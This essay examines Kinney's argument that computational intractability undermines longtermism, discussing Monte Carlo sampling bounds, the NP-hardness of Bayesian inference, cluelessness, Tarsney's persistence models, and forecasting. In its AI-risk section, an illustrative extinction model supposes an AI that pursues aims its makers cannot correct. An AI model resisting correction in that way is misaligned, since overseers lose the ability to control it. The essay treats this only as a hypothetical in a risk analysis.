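In the discussion, Kinney said that the best way for longtermists to avoid the problem was to give every event a positive probability, put limits on harms and costs, and hope that simulations are accurate enough. To simulate a network, a computer draws a truth value for each proposition at random, parents first, using the probabilities in the tables. It repeats this many times and counts how often the catastrophe happens.

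How many samples does it need? Let p be the true probability, N the number of samples and S the number in which the catastrophe happens. We want S/N to be within e of p, except with a small failure probability f. For any positive number s, Markov's inequality gives

P(S − Np ≥ Ne) ≤ (average of exp(s(S − Np))) / exp(sNe).

Because the samples are independent, the average is a product of N factors, and a lemma by Hoeffding shows that each is at most exp(s²/8). The bound is therefore exp(Ns²/8 − sNe), which is smallest when s = 4e, where it equals exp(−2Ne²). Estimates that are too low obey the same bound, so the total chance of failure is at most 2 exp(−2Ne²). Setting this equal to f gives

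N = ln(2/f) / (2e²).

The size of the network doesn't appear in this formula, although each sample takes longer to draw from a larger network. With f = 0.0001, an error of 0.05 needs about 1,980 samples, and an error of 0.0001 needs about 495 million.

Kinney uses the same two errors to argue that precise estimates take a lot of computing time. He calculates that if the less precise estimate takes a minute, the more precise one takes about 174 days. His arithmetic is right, since the more precise estimate needs 250,000 times as many samples, but the one-minute figure implies a rate of only 33 samples a second. At a million samples a second, the more precise estimate takes about eight minutes.

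Very small probabilities are a better example for Kinney. To estimate a probability of one in ten million to within a tenth of its value, the formula asks for about 5 × 10¹⁶ samples, or some 1,570 years at the same speed. But the formula allows for the worst case, a probability near one half, where the results vary most. Pradhan and Dagum (2013), in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*, give a count that takes the probability p into account. For a relative error r, it is

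N = 4 ln(2/f) / (p r²).

In this example, that comes to about 40 billion samples, or 11 hours of computing. The formula requires the probability we are trying to find, so the computer instead draws samples until the event has happened a set number of times, here about 3,130.

If the event is impossible, sampling never reaches that count. Sampling can't prove that a probability is zero, but with a threshold it doesn't have to. If the probability of a catastrophe were at least one in 100 million, the threshold from the start of this section, the chance of drawing a billion samples without one would be at most e⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1 in 20,000. Drawing the billion samples takes about 17 minutes. Thresholds and sampling together answer Kinney's argument quite well, as long as people only want to know what their theory implies before they look at any evidence.

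### Why evidence makes sampling hard

People usually want to know how probable a catastrophe is given what they have observed. The obvious method is to discard every sample that doesn't match the observations. Suppose a theory gives each of 30 observations a probability of one half, independently. Only about one sample in a billion will match them all, so keeping 1,980 samples takes about 25 days at a million samples a second. With 60 observations, it takes about 72 million years. This happens even with ordinary observations, because any sufficiently detailed record is improbable.

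*Likelihood weighting* wastes fewer samples. It fixes the observed propositions at their values, samples the others, and weights each sample by the probability of the observations given their parents. Pradhan and Dagum explain that this method can still take exponential time when the evidence is rare. Estimating the joint probability of the evidence and the catastrophe, then dividing by a separate estimate of the probability of the evidence, doesn't help either. If both probabilities are around one in a million, an error of 0.0001 in each estimate makes the ratio meaningless.

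As Huggins recounts, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating a probability given evidence in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. No fast deterministic method can therefore do it for every network unless P equals NP. Fast randomised methods can't either, unless they can solve every problem in NP, which specialists doubt.

We can see why by adding three propositions to Cooper's network:

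- V, the catastrophe, which has no parents and a probability of one half.
- Z, which is true only if 2n fair coins all land heads, so its probability is 1/2²ⁿ.
- E, the evidence, which is true if V and Y are both true, or if V is false and Z is true.

(A chain of extra nodes combines the coins, as it did the clauses.) Given E, the probability of the catastrophe is

P(V | E) = P(Y) / (P(Y) + 1/2²ⁿ).

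If nothing satisfies the formula, this probability is zero. If something does, P(Y) is at least 1/2ⁿ and the probability is at least 1/(1 + 1/2ⁿ). That lower bound is 8/9 with three variables and almost exactly 1 with 100. A method that could estimate the probability to within 0.4 would therefore solve satisfiability. This is a much more serious difficulty than the threshold one, because the person has to choose between "impossible" and "almost certain", and a mistake could be catastrophic.

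The example depends on evidence that excludes some possibilities completely. Suppose instead that E comes from an instrument that is wrong one time in ten. With 100 variables and at most one satisfying choice, nearly every positive reading is a false alarm. The probability of V is then easy to estimate, because it stays very close to one half whether or not the formula can be satisfied.

Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, gave a fast randomised method for networks without "extreme" conditional probabilities. In every table, the ratio of the largest to the smallest probability given to each truth value must be no more than a fixed power of the network's size. In the famine table from the first section, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0 for "true", so the ratio is infinite. If the zero were 0.001, the ratio would be 400.

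Kinney describes the requirement differently, as the assumption that every complete description has a positive probability. That assumption is not enough, because we could replace every zero in the hard example with a number so tiny that the answer barely changes. Every description would then be possible, but the ratios would be enormous and the problem as hard as before. The assumption is also stricter than necessary in another respect. According to Pradhan and Dagum, only the tables of the observed propositions and the proposition in question have to meet the requirement, so the rest of the network may contain zeros.

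Kinney doesn't mention that, in Pradhan and Dagum's worst-case bound, each observed or queried proposition multiplies the number of samples by the ratio. With a ratio of 3, five such propositions multiply the number by 243, and thirty multiply it by about 200 trillion. Pradhan and Dagum add that their method usually stops far sooner.

These results don't establish how hard it is to compute with the theories that people actually hold. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) argues that worst-case hardness is no reason to give up on faster methods, and describes one that finds and restructures the parts of a network that most hinder a sampling algorithm. But Pradhan and Dagum warn that exact inference can be impractical in real-world networks too. Someone would have to write down a theory of a given catastrophe and try the calculation to find out whether it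 is tractable.

### Whether P equals NP

Everything so far assumes that P does not equal NP. That question was still open on 3 December 2026, when the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*. But by then AI systems had just settled two closely related questions.

The first concerns how slow the best method for satisfiability has to be. Many researchers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found. Its running time grows more slowly than any exponential, though the result does not show that it is polynomial. The algorithm also counts the satisfying choices, which gives the exact probability of the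 last node in Cooper's network.

OpenAI announced a similar algorithm. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store, so nobody can use it to forecast anything. The refutation does undercut Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag's argument that efficient inference needs small treewidth, because they relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). It doesn't affect Cooper's theorem, which doesn't depend on that hypothesis.

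The second result came on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains it using the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, a reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications still gives the determinant, but the new proofs show that no sequence of polynomial length gives the permanent. This doesn't settle P versus NP, since ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply.

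The computer scientist Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the October result, then raised it to 96 after the November one. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof now felt near. Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see a proof, but he also believes that P ≠ NP, which Kinney's argument assumes.

Even if P equals NP, forecasters might be no better off. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, yet it needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps when n is 10. A proof that P equals NP might also show that a fast method exists without identifying it. In the 1970s Leonid Levin described a procedure that runs all possible programs side by side and checks their output. If P equals NP, this procedure already finds a satisfying choice in polynomial time whenever there is one. But if the fast program is 10,000 bits long, the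 procedure may be about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times slower than that program. Fortnow points out that, conversely, P may differ from NP while existing software handles the problems people care about well.

Kinney suggests that longtermists could gain a lot by putting some effort into P versus NP, through looking for a proof and designing new algorithms. He writes that if P equals NP, people might become far better at forecasting and preventing catastrophes. He acknowledges that such algorithms could make AI more dangerous, so he favours funding organisations that put safety first.

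The case for funding research on P versus NP was stronger in 2022 than it is now. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI set a model to work on six famous open problems, including P versus NP, and that the effort grew to as many as 10,000 AI agents at once. A charitable donor would add little to that. A proof that P ≠ NP would only confirm that the obstacle is real, while a practical method for NP-hard problems could break widely used encryption, as Basu and Sabin note. Longtermists who want better forecasts would probably do more good by paying for inference methods suited to particular kinds of network, which can work whether or not P equals NP.

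## What follows for near-term giving and for AI risk

Kinney's conclusion depends on his standard that a principle guides action only if people can efficiently work out its verdict in every case. "Keep your promises" fails this standard. Suppose someone promises to pay a friend £10 if at least one assignment of truth values satisfies a certain logical formula with 10,000 variables. To find out whether they owe the money, they have to solve a satisfiability problem, and no method solves all such problems quickly unless P equals NP. But nobody would conclude from this that people can't tell whether to keep ordinary promises.

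Longtermism might also fail the milder test of giving usable answers in most cases people face, but Cooper's theorem can't show that it does, because the theorem is about the worst case.

### Saving a drowning child

Kinney wants effective altruists to go back to helping people who are in danger now. His model is Peter Singer's 1972 thought experiment, in which a passer-by can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond by ruining some nice clothes. Singer argued that rich people have a similar duty to the global poor. In *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, Kinney says that this duty doesn't depend on how well we can predict the future, because the child is drowning in front of us and we can be confident that jumping in will save them.

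These are still predictions, though easy ones, and they cover only the next few minutes. The rescue will also have effects throughout the child's life and long afterwards. One of Kinney's readers objected that it must be just as hard to compute whether all these effects are good on balance. If we ought to save the child because that does the most good, Kinney's argument seems to undermine this duty as well.

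The objection is correct, as a small change to the earlier donor example shows. Suppose a theory implies that rescuing the child saves one life for certain but also causes the 2ⁿ⁺¹ deaths if the last node is true. Someone who maximises expected value should then rescue the child only if no choice of truth values satisfies the formula. A fast method for making this decision under any theory would therefore solve satisfiability quickly. This theory is absurd, but a worst-case result applies to all theories, including absurd ones.

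Moral rules can also be intractable to apply. The same reader mentioned absolutist views that forbid any act with a non-zero probability of killing someone. If an act kills someone exactly when the last node is true, such a rule forbids it exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies the formula. Applying the rule therefore means solving the positive-probability problem, even without astronomical death tolls. The rule also doesn't allow anyone to ignore probabilities below a threshold, as longtermists can.

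In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, Stenseke (2024) finds similar computational problems across moral philosophy. Stenseke's first example is a salad bar, where thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads. A person who imagined one every second would need about 34 years to find the best. Taking every ingredient one likes is much quicker, but some may not go together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. Plans can go wrong in the same way, since steps that are good separately may be bad together.

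Consequentialists also have to infer causes and effects in a changing world that they can observe only in part. Deontologists, who judge acts by duties and rules, run into hard problems when they apply general rules, reason logically about them or anticipate what other people will do. Virtue ethicists, who start from good character, run into them in learning. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and that machines will have to settle for answers they can reach in time instead of the best ones. Rejecting every moral theory that is computationally hard in the worst case would therefore mean rejecting most of longtermism's rivals too.

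Another reader asked why the argument should apply only to longtermism. Kinney replied that we should be sceptical when someone gives a positive probability to an event that has never happened, and nobody has a well-worked-out model of the process that would produce it. He thinks long-term predictions are more often of this kind. Predicting that someone can rescue a drowning child is different, because people have done it before.

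That is sensible, but it depends little on computational complexity. A model of extinction from AI with three propositions would be easy to calculate by hand, and Kinney says that such a model wouldn't justify the probability it gives. Nobody can calculate all the consequences of saving a child, yet he has no doubts about saving one. In both cases he bases his judgment on the evidence rather than on how hard the computation is.

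Computational complexity still plays a smaller role. Kinney argues that people can't in general infer from their beliefs whether an unprecedented event is possible, so we should ask them for a demonstrably tractable model before we make massive sacrifices. This is a fair reason not to accept a probability without a model behind it, but people's record of misjudging unfamiliar things is probably a better one.

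### Cluelessness

Philosophers had raised other doubts, unrelated to computation, about predicting the consequences of our acts. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves starts with trivial acts, such as stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children some of them conceive, and so everything those children and their descendants do. Such effects are unlikely to cancel out. If each of n independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of n, so 10,000 effects leave a difference on the order of 100 units.

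Greaves thinks that this is harmless for decisions. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator's birth, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does, so these effects drop out of the expected value. She calls this *simple* cluelessness. (A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that her way of separating simple cases from complex ones fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.)

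In *complex* cluelessness, we have real reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives adds people to the population, but lower child mortality also affects how many children parents have. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good for later generations, and also that it would be bad. In a talk to students, Greaves (2020) praised the charity evaluator GiveWell for adding many effects to its analysis of bed nets since 2012, including non-fatal illness and mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. But the analysis still included almost nothing about effects on the size of later generations. Greaves argued that if humanity lasts for thousands of generations, those effects will outweigh the 60 or so years of life that a rescued child gains, even in expectation,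 but she didn't know whether they would be good or bad.

This is a serious problem for Kinney's advice to return to near-term aid. A faster computer wouldn't solve it, because donors have no agreed way of weighing the reasons and so no single theory to compute from. Greaves explores representing such a donor's beliefs with a set of probability functions. Under one permissive rule, an act is allowed unless some other act has a higher expected value on every function in the set. If giving bed nets has a higher expected value than keeping the money on some functions and a lower one on others, the donor may do either.

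Kinney could answer that we must save people in danger regardless of the distant effects. That would preserve the duty to save the drowning child, but it would no longer show that aid does more good than work on the far future.

Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, offer a more general response. They distinguish between whether an option is rational and whether a person's way of choosing it is rational. People who can't work out the long-run effects of their choices may be rational to use a simple rule that ignores some or all of those effects. Otherwise they might never decide, or might put far too much effort into deciding. If this is right, people can act reasonably without computing what an ideal calculator would choose, and Kinney's standard for guiding action is too strict.

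But longtermists can use simple rules too. The forum post *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* questions whether rules that work well on familiar scales also work over the very long term. This is a reasonable doubt, since nobody can observe how a rule performs over a thousand years.

### How long an effect must last

Tarsney examines a different weakness, which is that the good we do may not last. His standard for what people ought to do already allows for their mental limits, because it uses the probabilities that their evidence supports given their actual ability to reason, not those they would reach with unlimited computing power.

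Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to reduce the risk of human extinction. To estimate its effect, he supposes that humanity could change its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours that people will work in that time, so it changes the chance by

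0.01 × 20,000 / 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

He considers this figure far too pessimistic, and uses it to make the test hard for longtermism.

The benefit then lasts until some event makes the earlier success irrelevant. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or another civilisation might arise that would have filled the gap. If such *nullifying events* happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ, which adds up to 1/r years on average. Suppose people stay on Earth and civilisation goes on producing 6 billion years of healthy life every year, or 600,000 times what the health programmes produce. Ignoring the date at which the Earth becomes uninhabitable, the longtermist project is worth

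2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 600,000 / r = 0.000000012 / r

times as much as the health programmes. It is the better choice only if nullifying events are rarer than about one in 83 million years.

In Tarsney's other model, people begin to settle the stars in a thousand years' time, at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time, and the project wins if nullifying events are rarer than one in about 7,400 years. The table gives the project's value as a multiple of the health programmes' value:

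| Average time between nullifying events | People stay on Earth | People settle space |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 10 million years | 0.12 | 1.5 billion |
| 1 billion years | 4.7 | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ |

A little uncertainty favours longtermism because the numbers in the last column grow so fast. Suppose we give space settlement a probability of one in a thousand and, if it happens, give the same probability to nullifying events occurring only once in a million years. This combination alone makes the project worth about 47 times as much as the health programmes. Tarsney thinks longtermism passes his test if we simply maximise expected value, but he worries that it may do so only because of minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs.

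Kinney can object that a person's other beliefs might already rule out the scenarios that receive these small probabilities. But the calculation takes only a few lines. The hard part is estimating how often nullifying events will happen and how much a million dollars can do, which requires evidence rather than computing time.

### Climate change, nuclear war and AI

Kinney takes some catastrophic risks seriously. He includes climate change because data support the models of it, and nuclear war because the weapons exist and well-supported models describe what would happen if several of them exploded. He adds that neither cause is especially longtermist, since both threaten people alive now. A reader replied that this is no objection to longtermism and may only mean that longtermists should work on climate change instead of AI.

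Kinney denied that there is any such model for human extinction caused by AI. He also pointed out in 2022 that nobody knew whether a superintelligence able to threaten humanity was physically possible.

The comparison with nuclear war supports Kinney's argument less than it appears to, because models of explosions predict what a war would do, not how likely one is. That likelihood depends on leaders, alliances and accidents, which are about as hard to model as anything in AI. Kinney seems to accept the risk because the weapons exist and people could use them. The climate models he relies on support a risk of extreme harm, which need not mean extinction. Requiring a model of AI risk to go all the way to extinction would therefore hold AI to a stricter test than nuclear war or climate change.

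One reader argued that AI far exceeding human abilities must be possible if minds are physical, since we could in principle scan the brain of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann and run the copy faster. Kinney answered that we can imagine things that physics forbids, such as speeding up an object that already moves at the speed of light. He added that brains might compute at a level below neurons, which a scan would miss, or that there might be physical limits on how fast the copy could run. He conceded that if copying a brain is impossible, his own assumption that the limits on computers apply to human minds becomes less plausible.

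Part of this exchange is now out of date. The results that Anthropic and OpenAI released in the autumn of 2026, described in the previous section, settled two questions about computation that human specialists had left open, and they did not require scanning a brain. Machines can therefore surpass people at some of the most demanding intellectual work. This doesn't show that a machine could surpass people at everything, or that it would be dangerous, but it makes it much harder to defend a probability of zero on the ground that physics might not allow such machines.

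Kinney also distrusts expert surveys. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who cited a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine learning researchers. On average, they gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2025, and a 50 per cent chance that it would by 2061. No such system existed by the end of 2025, but that is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy, since the researchers had given it only a 10 per cent chance. More importantly, the question was about AI's abilities rather than catastrophe, so even a perfect answer would supply only one number in a model of extinction.

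Suppose we build such a model with invented numbers. AI that outperforms people at nearly everything has a probability of 0.5. If it exists, there is a 0.1 probability that it pursues aims its makers can't correct, and if it does that, a 0.2 probability that humanity dies out. The probability of extinction by this route is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01.

The model is tractable, so it meets one of Kinney's two requirements. The other is that data support it. Trends in what AI systems can do provide evidence about the first number, and experiments on existing systems provide evidence about the second, though later systems may behave differently. There is hardly any evidence about the third, because humanity has never died out, and if that number is 0 instead of 0.2, the model's answer is also 0. A model that predicted a disaster short of extinction would have a better chance of meeting both requirements,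 and as with climate change, it could still justify costly action.

### Models, forecasts and resilience

Under the heading "Models, not Forecasts", Kinney advises effective altruists to spend more on modelling and less on forecasting, including sites such as Metaculus that collect predictions from the public. He says they should model any complex system they suspect could cause a catastrophe, compare the model with data and refine it.

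Several readers defended forecasters. One gave the example of predicting whether Alexander Lukashenko would remain president of Belarus. A forecaster can't learn every relevant fact, but can start from how long similar dictators have lasted and then adjust for current events. This works because there have been many dictators. AI risk has no comparable set of past cases, since we know of no species that has built machines smarter than itself.

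The evidence on long-range forecasts is thin and mostly discouraging. As Tarsney recounts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of political experts' forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead, but stayed above it. Fye and colleagues reported in 2013 that long-term forecasts did worse than random guessing. In this research "long-term" usually means ten years or a little more, and many of the old forecasts are too vague to score fairly. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead.

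One reader pointed to a review of past futurists, many of whose predictions had come true. Kinney replied that these writers had mostly said what they thought would happen rather than assigned probabilities, and that it was unclear how anyone should have acted on their predictions. The reader thought it would be enough to find people who had set out to change something 10 or 20 years ahead and had succeeded. There must be many, but a fair test would also count those who tried and failed.

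Even an excellent forecasting record is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities accurately. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 3,000 independent events a one-in-a-thousand chance, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were exactly right, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of this result (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). So it takes thousands of forecasts to begin to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from zero, but only about 30 for a 10 per cent chance. Kinney's doubts about forecasting are therefore strongest against longtermists who rely on tiny probabilities, and weaker against those who think an AI catastrophe is fairly likely.

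A reader observed that people often take explicit models too literally, trusting oversimplified models of the economy or overlooking extreme outcomes that climate models may miss. Forecasters can help by estimating numbers that no data set contains, while a model shows which of those numbers matter most. Kinney makes a good case for more modelling, but his complexity argument is no reason to do less forecasting, since models can be intractable too.

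Modelling also costs money, and Kinney recommends it before anyone has established that the catastrophe is possible. He asks for a tractable model first only when an action would impose massive costs. By that standard, he could support a lot of research on AI risk but ask for much stronger evidence before society gives up a valuable technology.

Kinney agreed with a reader who suggested that his argument left room for making the world more resilient instead of predicting particular disasters. Resilience avoids much of the computational problem, because one well-understood danger can be enough to justify it. A country whose crops fail one year in seven has good reason to store food, and the store will also help after a volcanic eruption or a war that nobody foresaw. How much more to store for those rarer disasters still depends on how probable they are, and stored food doesn't help against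 a disaster that kills everyone.
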